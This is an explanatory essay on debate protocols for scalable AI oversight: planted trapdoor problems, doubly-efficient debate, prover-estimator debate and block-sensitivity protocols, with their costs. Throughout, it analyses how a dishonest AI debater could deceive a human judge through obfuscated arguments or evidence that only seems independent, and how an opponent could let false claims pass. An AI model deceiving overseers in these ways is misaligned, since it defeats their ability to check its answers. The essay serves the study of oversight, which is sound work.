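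### Planting problems with known answers

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still describes the problem as an area of active research. One attempted solution tests whether Alice could know what she claims to know. In the prime-number debate, she claims to know that each interval contains no factor. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes that Bob challenge her with a related problem he has built around a secret solution, or trapdoor.

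Bob picks two random primes, multiplies them, and asks a copy of Alice, which has not seen the debate, about intervals for the new number. If the copy claims that none of the intervals contains a factor, Bob knows where the flaw is. He can continue the debate on the interval that does contain one, so a single judgement query is enough.

This works only if Bob can create a problem together with its solution and the copy can't distinguish it from the problems that come up in real debates. If Bob chose his primes in an unusual way, the copy might notice and answer "I don't know" only when the problem was planted.

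Cryptographic hash functions give one example that meets these conditions and one that doesn't. They turn any input into a scrambled output that is easy to compute but infeasible to control. Suppose the problem is to find an input that produces a given output. Bob can pick an input at random, compute its output, and set that as the target. The target looks random to anyone who doesn't know the input. But in a proof-of-work problem, like those used in cryptocurrency mining, the target is fixed in advance, such as an output that starts with a long run of zeros. Bob would have to find an input that meets it, which is as hard as the problem Alice claims to have solved.

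The researchers also considered restricting debates to problems for which Bob could always plant a solution. He would write a problem and a candidate solution, and if the candidate failed, he would reverse the condition so that it succeeded. But reversing the condition can turn an easy problem into a hard one. Finding a path of at most a given length between two points in a network is easy, but finding a path longer than that without visiting any point twice is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. The restriction would therefore require honest debaters to solve problems beyond their abilities.

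A commenter on the post pointed out that even where planting works, the copy of Alice could answer "I don't know" every time. One of the researchers replied that this would count against her only if the planted problems were about as hard as the ones in her argument, and that they didn't know how to formalise this similarity usefully. An earlier protocol avoids the problem by having Alice write out the whole argument. Later protocols have Bob estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, or let him reject arguments that are too sensitive to small errors.

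## Does writing out the whole argument solve the problem, and who pays?

An obfuscated argument works because Alice never has to write most of it. She states a few claims in each round, and the flaw lies somewhere in the part of the tree that neither debater has worked out. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevent this by making Alice write out every step before Bob replies.

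Their protocol starts from a procedure M, a list of instructions that may be in code or in ordinary language. Some of the instructions put a question to a human. M reaches a verdict after at most T steps. For the ten-level majority tree, M can ask all 59,049 leaf questions and then work out the 29,524 majorities, so T is 88,573 if each answer or majority counts as one step. The debate has three stages:

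1. Alice writes down the result of every step of M. Where M asks a human, she writes the answer she predicts.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier results that it depends on.
3. The judge reads those entries and redoes that one step, asking an actual person if the step calls for it. Alice wins if her entry is right.

Bob points to an error in Alice's record, as he would name a faulty gate in a circuit, but he no longer needs unlimited computing power to find it. He runs M once, predicts the human answers as Alice should have done, and compares his record with hers. The first entry where they differ is her error. An honest Alice also runs M once. This takes each of them time proportional to T log T, where the logarithm comes from tracking positions in the record. The protocol is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.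 It doesn't limit the work of the dishonest debater, who loses even with unlimited computing power.

In the prime-number debate, Alice could claim without checking the possible factors that a 617-digit number had none. Under the new rules she would need to write a line for each possible factor, or about 10^308 lines. Bob can go through any argument that is short enough for Alice to write out.

The same rule stops an honest Alice whose evidence is too long. She can no longer defend a count of the primes up to 2^1000 by halving the range, because the full record would have a line for every number in that range. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that powerful AI systems may also carry out feasible computations that have no human-checkable transcript of manageable length.

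### The theorems and their costs

The paper proves several versions of the result. The next table lists the resources each one requires, up to constant factors. Here b is the length of a question to a human, S is the amount of memory M uses, and K is a measure of sensitivity explained below.

| Setting | Time for an honest debater | Judge's time | Judgement queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, judge reads the whole debate | T log T | S log T | constant |
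| Fixed answers, judge reads selected entries | T log T | b log T | constant |
| Varying answers | K²·T log T | K² + b log T | K² |
| Fixed answers, with a witness | T | b log T | constant |
| Varying answers, with a witness | K²·T log T | K² + b log T | K² |

The first row uses the halving method from the 2018 theory, applied to the contents of M's memory. Bob only has to rerun the disputed stretch in each round, and the stretches halve in length, so he runs fewer than 2T steps in total. The judge reads about log T snapshots of the memory, which is practical if M needs little memory.

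In the last two rows, Alice also supplies a witness, which is a proposed solution that M can check. For example, if a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in students without saying how to find out, the witness is a research plan with a justification for each part. M checks the justification before carrying out the plan. The debaters' times don't include the work of finding the witness. The fourth row lacks a logarithm that the second row has, which is probably an oversight in the paper because the protocol is the same.

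During training, a real person answers every judgement query. Once the models are in use, they still debate, but nobody judges the debate, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

### When people disagree about the answer

People often give different answers to the same question. The paper models this by treating each answer as if it came from a person picked at random. Alice then has to defend the claim that M would output yes with probability at least 2/3.

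Small errors in the predicted answers can add up over many steps. The K-Lipschitz condition limits this. Let O(z) be the probability that a person says yes to question z, and let O′(z) be a slightly different probability for each question. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input and every such O′,

change in the probability that M says yes ≤ K · (largest difference between O(z) and O′(z)).

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two statistics for a yes-or-no survey. If M outputs the average answer, an error of one percentage point in each person's probability of saying yes shifts the result by at most one point, so K is 1. If M outputs whether an odd number of people said yes, small errors can make the result unreliable. With 100 people whose answers each flip 1% of the time, the result is wrong 43% of the time. In the worst case, K grows in proportion to T.

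The protocol for varying answers has one round for each step of M. It depends on a precision parameter, which the paper calls d. Here it is D, to keep it apart from the depth of a tree, and its value is 150K, rounded up. Each round goes as follows:

1. Alice states a probability p that the next entry is true, given the earlier entries it depends on. For a purely mechanical step, p is 0 or 1.
2. A copy of Alice and a copy of Bob each choose a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's choice.
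3. The debaters add the two numbers and drop the whole part, so 0.62 and 0.75 give 0.37.
4. Alice writes "true" if the result is at most p, and "false" otherwise.
5. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it and disputes p.

If Bob stops the debate, the judge collects r answers to the disputed question. Bob wins if the share of yes answers differs from p by 1/(4D) or more, and otherwise Alice wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry, which is M's verdict, decides it.

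The 2018 theory covered only computations without randomness. Here, both debaters contribute to each random entry, because if Alice drew the entries alone, she could choose them to suit her claim. If either debater's number is uniformly random and independent of the other's, the result in the third step is also uniformly random, so one honest debater is enough to guarantee this. The copies are necessary because a debater who saw the other's number first could choose their own to produce any result they wanted.

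The thresholds leave room for sampling error. An honest debater estimates each probability by simulating many answers, and in almost every round the estimate is within 1/(8D) of the truth. Bob stops the debate when Alice's figure differs from his by at least 1/(2D), so her real error is at least 3/(8D). The judge's sample can be off by another 1/(8D), so the judge still measures an error of at least 1/(4D), which is what Bob needs to win. Bob may leave smaller errors unchallenged in every round, but each is less than 1/D, so the Lipschitz condition limits their combined effect on the verdict to K/D, or at most 1/150.

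With these rules, an honest Alice wins at least 3/5 of the time if her claim is correct, and an honest Bob limits her to winning at most 2/5 of the time if it is incorrect. The overseer can reach 99% reliability by taking the majority outcome of about 130 debates.

### Twenty million answers to one question

The size of the judge's sample is

r = 192 · D² · log 100.

The proof uses the natural logarithm, which makes log 100 about 4.6. Even for K = 1, where D is 150, r is about 19.9 million. At one minute per answer, settling a single disputed step takes 332,000 hours, or about 166 years of full-time work. By comparison, answering every leaf of the ten-level majority tree once takes 984 hours. Bob can force this much work in any debate by stopping it, whether or not he has a valid objection.

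The number is so large because the judge has to measure opinion very precisely. In the paper's caffeine example, Alice says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a certain study. Bob disputes this, and the judge asks human raters. For K = 1, Alice wins only if between 74.8% and 75.2% of them see the flaw. The proof uses a larger sample than this accuracy requires. By the usual survey formula, about 1.9 million answers would be enough, though they would still take one person 16 years to give.

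The debaters need even larger samples. For T = 59,049 and K = 1, an honest debater in the proof simulates about 67 million answers per step, or about four trillion in total. A model that could state accurate probabilities directly would not need these simulations.

The theorem therefore describes how the number of answers grows, but its constants are far too large to use with people. It also reduces the judge's work only if K grows more slowly than √T. In a split labelling of the majority tree, small errors double at each level, so K is 2^10, or 1,024, while √T is √59,049, or 243. The formula then requires 21 trillion answers. Each extra level quadruples this sample but only triples the number of leaves, so the theorem doesn't reduce the judge's work on these labellings at any depth.

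If people mostly agree, another method needs fewer queries. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer, to make a computation less sensitive to individual mistakes. M can use the majority opinion on each leaf instead of one random person's answer, which gives every leaf a fixed answer for Alice to write down. If at least 90% of people agree on each leaf, the judge can ask five people about the leaf Bob names, and their majority answer will match the majority opinion 99% of the time. This doesn't work when opinion is evenly divided.

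### A computer-checked proof

Irving also formalised the theorem for varying answers in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Irving announced this in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (2023), calling the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step". The formal version draws each random entry from an outside source instead of combining the debaters' numbers, and its constants differ from the paper's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues tell readers who are unsure to trust the constants in the formal version.

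According to the project's description, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the proof covers correctness, counts only questions to the oracle as time, and leaves out memory use. It also defines the Lipschitz condition slightly differently, which makes the theorem a little stronger. The computer check therefore confirms that the protocol reaches the right verdict with the stated probabilities, but not that debaters can predict human judgement as well as the theorem assumes.

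### The bill for the ten-level tree

If the leaves have fixed answers, the judge needs at most one judgement query for the ten-level majority tree. Alice has to write down all 59,049 leaf answers, and Bob has to predict them again to check her. If a model took one second per prediction, each debater would need 16 hours of computing. At twenty levels, the judge would still need at most one query, but each debater would need 110 years of computing, although many machines could share the work.

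Alice can shorten the record by writing down only the answers for a witness, a set of 1,024 leaves that is enough to prove the root is true. If the root is false, at least one of those answers must be wrong, and Bob can find it by checking 1,024 leaves instead of 59,049. The witness still doubles in size with every level, so at twenty levels Bob has about a million leaves to check, which takes 12 days at one second each. Alice may also have to predict many more answers than she writes down to find a witness.

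The record also has to be almost perfect. Suppose an honest Alice mispredicts one leaf in 1,000. Her full record then contains about 59 errors, and Bob wins if he can spot one of them, even if she is right about the root. To have a 99% chance of an error-free record, she could mispredict only about one leaf in 5.9 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that their model may overestimate how well AI systems can simulate human judgement, and they leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

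Chen and colleagues raise a different objection, that debate requires two models of equal ability, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. The theorems don't require equal ability, because an honest debater who can run M beats even a much more powerful opponent. But they do require an honest debater. If Bob learns to let false entries pass, the judge never hears of them. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) also argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict doesn't limit what else a transcript conveys to its reader.

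### Giving up recursion

The main argument for the protocol is that an honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem directly. In the 2018 theory, an honest model might have to search through every possible solution to win, which no real system could do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a law or contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions, so someone has to check the entire document anyway. With their protocol, the models do that checking and a person reads only a few sentences, however long the document is.

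Writing out the whole argument suits tasks where the full reasoning is long but manageable and human time is the scarce resource. It works much less well for a claim when most of the tree never needed examining. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, including all three who wrote the earlier paper, describes the loss of recursion as a significant sacrifice.

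In their example, an AI coder submits a large change to a piece of software. In a recursive debate, the reviewer might claim that one function returns the wrong value. The coder traces through the function, the reviewer disputes a call to a library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer then says the documentation is for a different version from the one in use, and a person settles the debate by checking the version number. If the coder has to write everything out first, it must document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism.

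Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not present the protocol as a full answer to obfuscation. In their conference slides, they listed obfuscated arguments as future work, along with questions that human judges systematically get wrong.

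## Can Bob win by estimating where errors may lie?

In the prime-number debate, Bob knows that one of Alice's intervals contains a factor of N but can't tell which, so under the earlier rules he could only guess. In prover-estimator debate, he can give probabilities instead. If there are three intervals, he gives each a one-in-three chance of containing the factor. Alice gains only if she can show where these estimates are wrong, and she doesn't know where the factor is either.

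Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed this protocol in June 2025, in the first version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in that version's main theorem by changing a definition, which also changed what the protocol can achieve.

### The rules

Alice is the prover, and Bob is the estimator. Alice breaks up each claim, as before, but she now also chooses where the debate continues. In the corrected version, the parties first agree on a number ρ, which limits how sensitive Alice's arguments may be to small errors. Alice then says whether the root is true, and Bob gives a probability p that it is. A trusted random draw comes out true with probability p, and Alice wins 1/ρ^(d+1) if it matches her answer. Each round after that has four steps:

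1. Alice says whether p is too high or too low, and splits the current claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. With three subclaims there are eight combinations, and their probabilities determine a probability for each subclaim.
3. A second draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and the combining rule turns it into a verdict v, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", she receives s·(v − p), where s is the stake for that round. If she said "too high", she receives s·(p − v). Bob receives the opposite amount.
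4. Alice picks a subclaim, and Bob's probability for it becomes the new p.

The stake is 1/ρ^d in the first round and grows by a factor of ρ each round, until it reaches 1 at the leaf. The judge's answer replaces v at the leaf, so a debate takes one judgement query. If the leaf question concerns part of a longer proof, a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies that part, so that she cannot adapt the proof to the path.

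The third step checks whether Bob is consistent. If his probabilities for the subclaims imply the probability he gave for the claim, v equals p on average and Alice gains nothing. She gains only if his estimate has moved in the direction she predicted.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim in the tree of ANDs with 59,049 leaves, exactly one leaf is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob gives the root a zero probability of being true, so Alice doesn't win the opening prize. He then says that exactly one of the three subclaims is false, with equal chances for each. This agrees with his estimate for the root, and he can do the same at every level. When the debate reaches a leaf, he gives it a 1 in 59,049 chance of being false. This estimate is correct on average, so Alice's expected payoff is zero, even though Bob never finds the flaw.

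### How far an error can spread

Bob may also lie about a true claim and try to hide the lie by spreading it thinly over many subclaims, but stability limits how thinly he can spread it.

A claim's decomposition into subclaims is ρ-stable if the combining rule gives the wrong verdict with probability at most ρε whenever the subclaims' answers are drawn from a joint distribution in which each answer is wrong with probability at most ε. This must hold for every ε and every such distribution.

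For example, suppose a claim about a drug is true if most studies favour it, and 66 out of 99 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected number of wrong ones is at most 66ε. Every combination that overturns the majority uses up at least 17 of them, so the total probability of such combinations is at most

66ε/17, or about 3.9ε.

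As the number of studies grows, the ratio approaches (2/3)/(1/6) = 4, so ρ = 4 is enough for any number of studies that divide this way. An error of one percentage point in each estimate can shift the verdict by at most four points. If only 50 of the 99 studies favour the drug, one wrong study among those 50 overturns the majority, and ρ is 50.

For an AND of q true subclaims, ρ is q, because Bob can say that one subclaim is false without committing to which one. For a majority of three, ρ is 2 if the subclaims split two to one and 3/2 if they are unanimous. The smallest valid ρ equals the fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from query complexity.

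### Why the stakes grow

The stakes must rise as fast as Bob can reduce his error. In the ten-level majority tree with a split labelling and a true root, ρ is 2. If Bob admits that the root is true, Alice wins only the opening prize of 1/2,048.

Suppose Bob instead gives the root a probability of one half. Alice says this is too low. To stay consistent, Bob must give the three subclaims probabilities that make their majority true only half the time. His least conspicuous option is to say that each of the two true subclaims has a 25% chance of being false, and that they are never false together. His error on each is then a quarter, compared with a half at the root. Alice picks one of the two, and the stake doubles.

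Bob can halve his error at every level, but the stake doubles, so the product of the two stays at 1/2,048. At the leaf, where the stake is 1 and his error is 1/2,048, the judge's answer exposes the error and Alice gains 1/2,048 on average. If Bob admits the truth earlier, she gains the same amount in that round. She also has an even chance of winning the opening prize, so Bob's lie raises her expected payoff from 1/2,048 to 1.5/2,048.

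If the stakes grew more slowly than Bob could shrink his error, his lie would count for less at each level, and he could deny true claims with little penalty.

### The correction

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explained stability with an example. If Bob believes each subclaim with 90% probability, he should believe the main claim with, say, 95%. This can happen if the subclaims fail independently, because several are then unlikely to fail at once. But Bob can say that the studies share a flaw and there is a 10% chance they are all wrong together. Each study then has a 90% probability of being right, and so does the main claim.

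The first version excluded this case because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that each study is right given the answers for the studies before it. If all the studies fail together, Bob's probability for the second study drops to zero once the first turns out to be wrong. That estimate is off by 100 percentage points instead of 10, and the definition covered only small conditional errors. The corrected version uses marginal probabilities, the chance that each study is right regardless of the others.

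With marginal probabilities, ρ cannot be less than 1, because Bob can always put all his errors into the same scenario. The first version assumed ρ = 1/2, which would have made errors shrink on the way up the tree. In the corrected version, errors grow slowly at best.

### What the theorem guarantees

For an honest Alice, the theorem has two conditions. Her argument must be ρ-stable at every step, and she must be able to answer every subclaim that can come up. On questions that meet both, her expected payoff is at least

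1/ρ^(d+1),

whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

For a dishonest Alice, neither condition is needed. Whatever her strategy, some Bob can keep her average payoff below

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

The margin η can be any positive number, but a smaller one requires a larger Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure his size as a circuit that can call on Alice's own strategy at each gate, and show that

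O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²)

gates are enough, where n is the length of the question in bits.

If Alice answers 90% of questions correctly, Bob can therefore limit her reward to 0.9/ρ^(d+1) + η. She gets more by being honest as long as η is less than a tenth of 1/ρ^(d+1).

The order of moves matters because Bob bases his estimates on Alice's current strategy and may need new ones if she changes it. Game theorists use the term Stackelberg equilibrium for the outcome when one player commits to a strategy first, knowing that the other will choose the best reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if Alice commits first and her payoff is close to the best she can get, she answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly. If the conditions hold on nearly all questions and every margin is 1% of the honest payoff, she is wrong on fewer than 5%. For training, they recommend updating Bob several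 times for each update to Alice, so that she learns from debates against an opponent who has adapted to her.

### Estimates that Alice can't tell from the truth

Bob can't be expected to know the truth about every subclaim, so the proof asks for something weaker. Let a test f be any small calculation that looks at a question, a set of answers to the subclaims and Bob's estimates, and may consult Alice's strategy. Bob's estimates are indistinguishable from the truth if, for every such test,

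|average of f with the true answers − average of f with answers drawn from Bob's estimates| < δ.

The averages run over the whole distribution of questions.

Alice's payoff in a round is such a test, because her strategy determines which direction she names and which subclaim she picks. If she could reliably find Bob's errors, her choices would distinguish his estimates from the truth. No such test can do this, so she gains less than 2δ on average in each round, whatever she does. The proof sets δ = η/(2d+1), which keeps her total gain over the debate below η on average.

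To show that such estimates exist, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use online gradient descent, a method that improves a guess in small steps as new errors come to light:

1. Start with some set of estimates for Bob.
2. Find a test whose two averages differ by at least δ.
3. Shift the estimates slightly in the direction that reduces the difference, and adjust them so that they are still valid probabilities.
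4. Repeat until no such test is left.

A standard theorem about gradient descent implies that the average loss over T steps exceeds the loss from always giving the true answers by at most a constant times √(2^q/T). Each step in which a test succeeds adds at least δ to the total excess, so the process must stop after about 2^q/δ² steps. The finished Bob is a circuit that applies all the corrections in turn.

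No one can run this procedure, because its second step compares Bob's estimates with the true answers to the subclaims, which take exponential computation to find. If researchers had those answers, they would not need the debate. The proof therefore shows that a fairly small Bob exists who can compete with Alice, but it does not give a way to find him.

In practice, researchers would have to hope that ordinary training finds such a Bob. Guan and Hou (2026) tried this with small language models in *When Debate Fails*. The models debated multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger models judged the leaves. They trained Bob to give accurate probabilities and Alice to earn rewards based on the judge's answers, updating Bob five times for each update to Alice.

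Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. With one-billion-parameter models, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice barely changed from her starting model. Models with three and eight billion parameters did not clearly do better. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, Bob's estimates were near 50% at every level, and Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

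Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how language models learn, and do not regard it as refuting the theory. But the limitations they list include small models, shallow trees and noisy judging. They also ran no test with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment is poor evidence about obfuscation. It does show, however, that suitable rewards are not enough to make the players learn the intended strategies.

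### What Bob has to pay

A lie leaves Alice worse off only if η is smaller than the payoff for honesty, 1/ρ^(d+1). Setting the two equal gives the least work Bob needs, with 1/η² equal to ρ^(2(d+1)). His work grows by a factor of ρ² with every level, while the tree grows by a factor of q. The protocol can take less work than evaluating the whole tree only if ρ is less than √q.

The width q also appears in the factor 2^(3q). This factor arises because Bob gives a separate probability for every combination of answers, and q subclaims have 2^q combinations. The next table compares three trees with ten levels, ignoring the theorem's constant factor.

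| | Majority of three, split | Majority of three, unanimous | Majority of 99, two thirds true |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Leaves | 59,049 | 59,049 | 9 × 10^19 |
| ρ^(2(d+1)) | 4.2 million | 7,500 | 1.8 × 10^13 |
| q·2^(3q) | 1,536 | 1,536 | 2.5 × 10^91 |
| Bob's gates per bit of the question | 6 × 10^11 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 4 × 10^106 |

On a split labelling of the ten-level majority tree, the Bob in the proof needs about ten million times as many gates as the tree has leaves, even for a one-bit question. Adding levels raises this ratio, because his work quadruples with each level while the number of leaves only triples.

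A unanimous tree is more favourable to Bob. His work grows by a factor of 2.25 per level, so the size of the tree eventually exceeds it. For a question of 1,000 bits, this happens at 84 levels, when the tree has more than 10^40 leaves.

The wide tree has the opposite problem. Its ρ is small compared with its width, so ρ^(2(d+1)) is far below the number of leaves, but the factor for the width exceeds 10^80. A tree of intermediate width doesn't help much. The narrowest two-thirds majority for which ρ² is less than q has 15 subclaims, and q·2^(3q) is then about 5 × 10^14.

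These figures use the largest η that could work. Penalising an Alice who is wrong on only 1% of questions requires an η a hundred times smaller, which multiplies Bob's work by 10,000.

These are all upper bounds from a proof that wasn't optimised to make them small, and a trained Bob might do as well with far less. If he recognised that 99 studies were broadly alike, he could describe them with a few numbers instead of 2^99. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this, and as it stands it shows a saving only in principle, for narrow, very deep trees.

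Training also requires many judgements from the overseer. Each debate takes one judgement query, but the payoffs for honesty and dishonesty differ by at most about 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/2,048 for the split labelling. The first version of the paper estimated that a useful training signal takes roughly the inverse of this difference, or about 2,000 debates. Measuring the difference may take many more. If chance moves Alice's payoff by about one half from debate to debate, bringing the sampling error down to 1/2,048 takes about a million debates, or almost nine years of full-time work at one minute per judgement. Unlike the lone overseer's hours, though, these judgements don't have to be repeated for each claim, since the trained models can answer other questions.

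### Arguments that are correct but delicate

Stability matters only when Alice is right, so soundness doesn't depend on it. Bob can limit her payoff even if she chooses subclaims that nobody can answer and arguments that fail at the slightest error.

Suppose the parties set ρ to 4, and Alice has a correct argument with three levels, each an AND of 99 subclaims. Bob can deny the root and say that one of the 99 subclaims is false, with each equally likely. His error on any one subclaim is then only 1/99, and after three levels it is 1/970,299. The stakes grow by a factor of 4 per level, far too little to offset the shrinking error. Alice expects to earn about 1/970,299, whereas a stable argument would have earned her at least 1/256.

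An overseer who sees such a low payoff can't tell whether Alice is lying or has a correct argument that is too delicate, and so gets no usable answer. But a dishonest Alice gains nothing from the instability, so it makes debate less useful but not less safe. This assumes that Bob plays close to his best. Against a badly trained Bob, Alice might earn a high payoff with false claims, and the overseer couldn't detect this from the payoff alone.

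Many arguments are delicate. In a mathematical proof, for example, every step has to be correct, so ρ equals the number of steps at each level, and Bob's work would grow as the square of the number of leaves. For such arguments, having Alice write everything out, as in doubly-efficient debate, takes less work if the whole argument is short enough.

The first version offered a way to make delicate arguments stable. If every human judgement has enough independent evidence behind it, Alice can replace that judgement with a majority vote over the pieces of evidence, a method John von Neumann used to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. But it is hard to know whether the evidence is independent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that an AI could present many pieces of evidence that seem independent but come from the same source, which would make an overseer overconfident.

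The corrected definition makes this remedy harder to use. Suppose a claim has three requirements, all true, and three pieces of evidence support each of them. Without the evidence, ρ is 3. With it, ρ for the claim as a function of the nine pieces is 4.5, because Bob can say that two pieces for the same requirement fail together. Extra evidence makes the argument more stable only if the rules prevent him from claiming that the pieces are correlated when they aren't.

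Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post but didn't think it should change many minds about recursive oversight. In her view, the protocol does not solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments, because the hard part was always accepting honest arguments that are large and delicate.

Barnes saw two remaining hopes. Most things that models have learned might have a compact and stable argument, or someone might design a protocol that detects when the debaters could have found a flaw if one existed. The honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. But she thought it was easy to find counterexamples, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations. Irving agreed with her and hoped for more experiments with people.

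To test how often stable arguments exist, Jacob Pfau, another researcher, suggested debating questions such as whether a certain textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could present a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. It is unclear what independent evidence for such an argument would look like.

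### An opponent who knows as much as Alice

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theorem gives both debaters access to the same set of heuristics, as if they were copies of one model. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, she might steer the debate in ways Bob couldn't defend against. In the formal result, Bob knows what Alice knows because his circuit can consult her strategy as often as it needs to. A real system would need some equivalent, such as letting Bob see Alice's reasoning.

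Even with a well-matched Bob, the guarantee holds only in the average case. Bob's estimates may be badly wrong on some questions, as long as Alice can't tell which ones. The judge's payoff in a single debate is therefore weak evidence of whether Alice was right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe that this kind of result requires an average-case analysis, but they have not proved it. Li and colleagues have since designed a different protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee that holds for every question.

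## When is exponential growth with depth unavoidable?

In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to adapt to how Alice argues. In Li and colleagues' October 2026 protocol, he needs only the combining rule and the labels Alice gives her subclaims. He uses these to work out how easily a few wrong labels would reverse her claim, then either rejects the decomposition or picks a subclaim at random. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can use far fewer judgement queries on the same tree if judgement is a black box. Both results depend on fractional block sensitivity, which equals the smallest valid ρ.

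### Measuring how easily a claim reverses

Suppose Alice breaks a claim into q subclaims and labels each one true or false. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose labels reverse the claim if all of them change and the other labels stay the same. Give every sensitive block S a weight w_S of zero or more, so that the blocks containing any one subclaim weigh at most 1 together. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that this allows:

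maximise Σ w_S, where the blocks containing subclaim i have a total weight of at most 1, for every i.

This is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the goal and all the limits are weighted sums. Small cases can be solved by hand:

- **AND of q true subclaims.** Each subclaim is a sensitive block on its own, because one false subclaim makes an AND false. Each of these blocks can have weight 1, which gives a total of q.
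- **Majority of 99, with 50 true.** Changing any one of the 50 reverses the majority, so there are 50 blocks of weight 1 and the total is 50.
- **Majority of three, split two to one.** Each of the two subclaims on the majority side is a block on its own, so the total is 2.
- **Majority of three, unanimous.** No single change reverses the claim, but any two do. Every subclaim belongs to two of the three pairs, so each pair can have a weight of 1/2, and the total is 3/2.

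A second linear program, called the dual, shows that these totals are the largest possible. It puts weights t_i on the subclaims instead of the blocks:

minimise Σ t_i, where the subclaims in every sensitive block have a total weight of at least 1.

No solution of the first program has a larger total than any solution of the second, so if a solution of each has the same total, both are optimal. For AND, a weight of 1 on every subclaim gives a total of q. When 50 of 99 subclaims are true, a weight of 1 on each true subclaim and 0 on the rest gives 50. For the split majority, the weights are 1, 1 and 0, and for the unanimous one, they are 1/2 on each subclaim.

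*Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) credits the definition to Avishay Tal and to Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan's *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013). The block weights connect it to ρ-stability. Scaled down, they are the probabilities of Bob's least conspicuous lie in prover-estimator debate, which is the lie that reverses the claim most often for a given error on each subclaim.

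### The protocol

The parties first agree on the combining rule, the depth d and a limit ρ. Alice says whether the root is true, and each level then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and labels each one. She loses if the combining rule, applied to her labels, doesn't give the answer she is defending.
2. Bob solves the dual program for her labels. If the smallest possible total is greater than ρ, her decomposition is too sensitive and she loses.
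3. Otherwise, Bob picks subclaim i with probability t_i divided by the total of all the weights, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

At the leaf, the judge answers the question, and Alice wins if her label matches. Each debate therefore takes at most one judgement query.

Bob can prove an objection in the second step by showing the judge a set of block weights that add up to more than ρ. At most q blocks need weights, so the proof is short even when the number of sensitive blocks is very large.

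In the ten-level majority tree with ρ = 2, Alice can defend a true claim by labeling two or all three of its subclaims true. Bob picks each subclaim labeled true with equal probability, which is one half if there are two and one third if there are three. If ρ = 3/2, Alice has to label all three subclaims true.

The protocol rejects the prime-number argument. Three intervals combined by AND have a sensitivity of 3, so with a limit of 2 Alice loses in the first round, even though Bob does not know where the factor is. She also loses in the same way with a correct proof that needs three steps at some level.

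### A false claim loses at least once in ρ^d debates

Suppose Alice is defending a wrong answer, and her labels pass both checks. At least one label must be wrong, because correct labels would lead to the correct answer. Let S be the set of all the wrong ones. Correcting exactly those labels would reverse her answer, which makes S a sensitive block. Bob's weights on S therefore add up to at least 1, while his weights on all the subclaims add up to at most ρ. He picks a subclaim from S with probability at least

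1/ρ.

When he does, Alice is again defending a wrong answer, one level further down. The same argument applies at every level, so with probability at least ρ^(−d) she either fails a check or reaches the leaf with a wrong label, and loses either way.

If the overseer repeats the debate m times, a false claim survives every debate with probability at most (1 − ρ^(−d))^m. About ρ^d·ln(1/ε) debates reduce this to ε. For a question of n bits, Li and colleagues require an error that shrinks as a power of 1/n, which takes on the order of ρ^d·log n debates. The next table applies the formula to the ten-level majority tree.

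| | Split labelling, ρ = 2 | Unanimous labelling, ρ = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|
| ρ^10 | 1,024 | 58 |
| Debates to catch a false claim 95% of the time | 3,067 | 172 |
| Debates to catch a false claim 99% of the time | 4,714 | 264 |
| Time for 99%, at one minute per judgement | 79 hours | 4.4 hours |

Reading every leaf would take 984 hours. The number of debates grows by a factor of ρ with each level, while Bob's work in prover-estimator debate grows by a factor of ρ². The width matters only through ρ.

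In the unanimous case, Alice must label every subclaim true, so she is in effect claiming that all 59,049 leaves are true. If the root is false, at least 1,024 leaves, or about one in 58, must be false, and Bob's choices amount to drawing a leaf at random. Random leaves can therefore test Alice's claim, although they can't determine whether the root is true in general.

### Honest play works against any opponent

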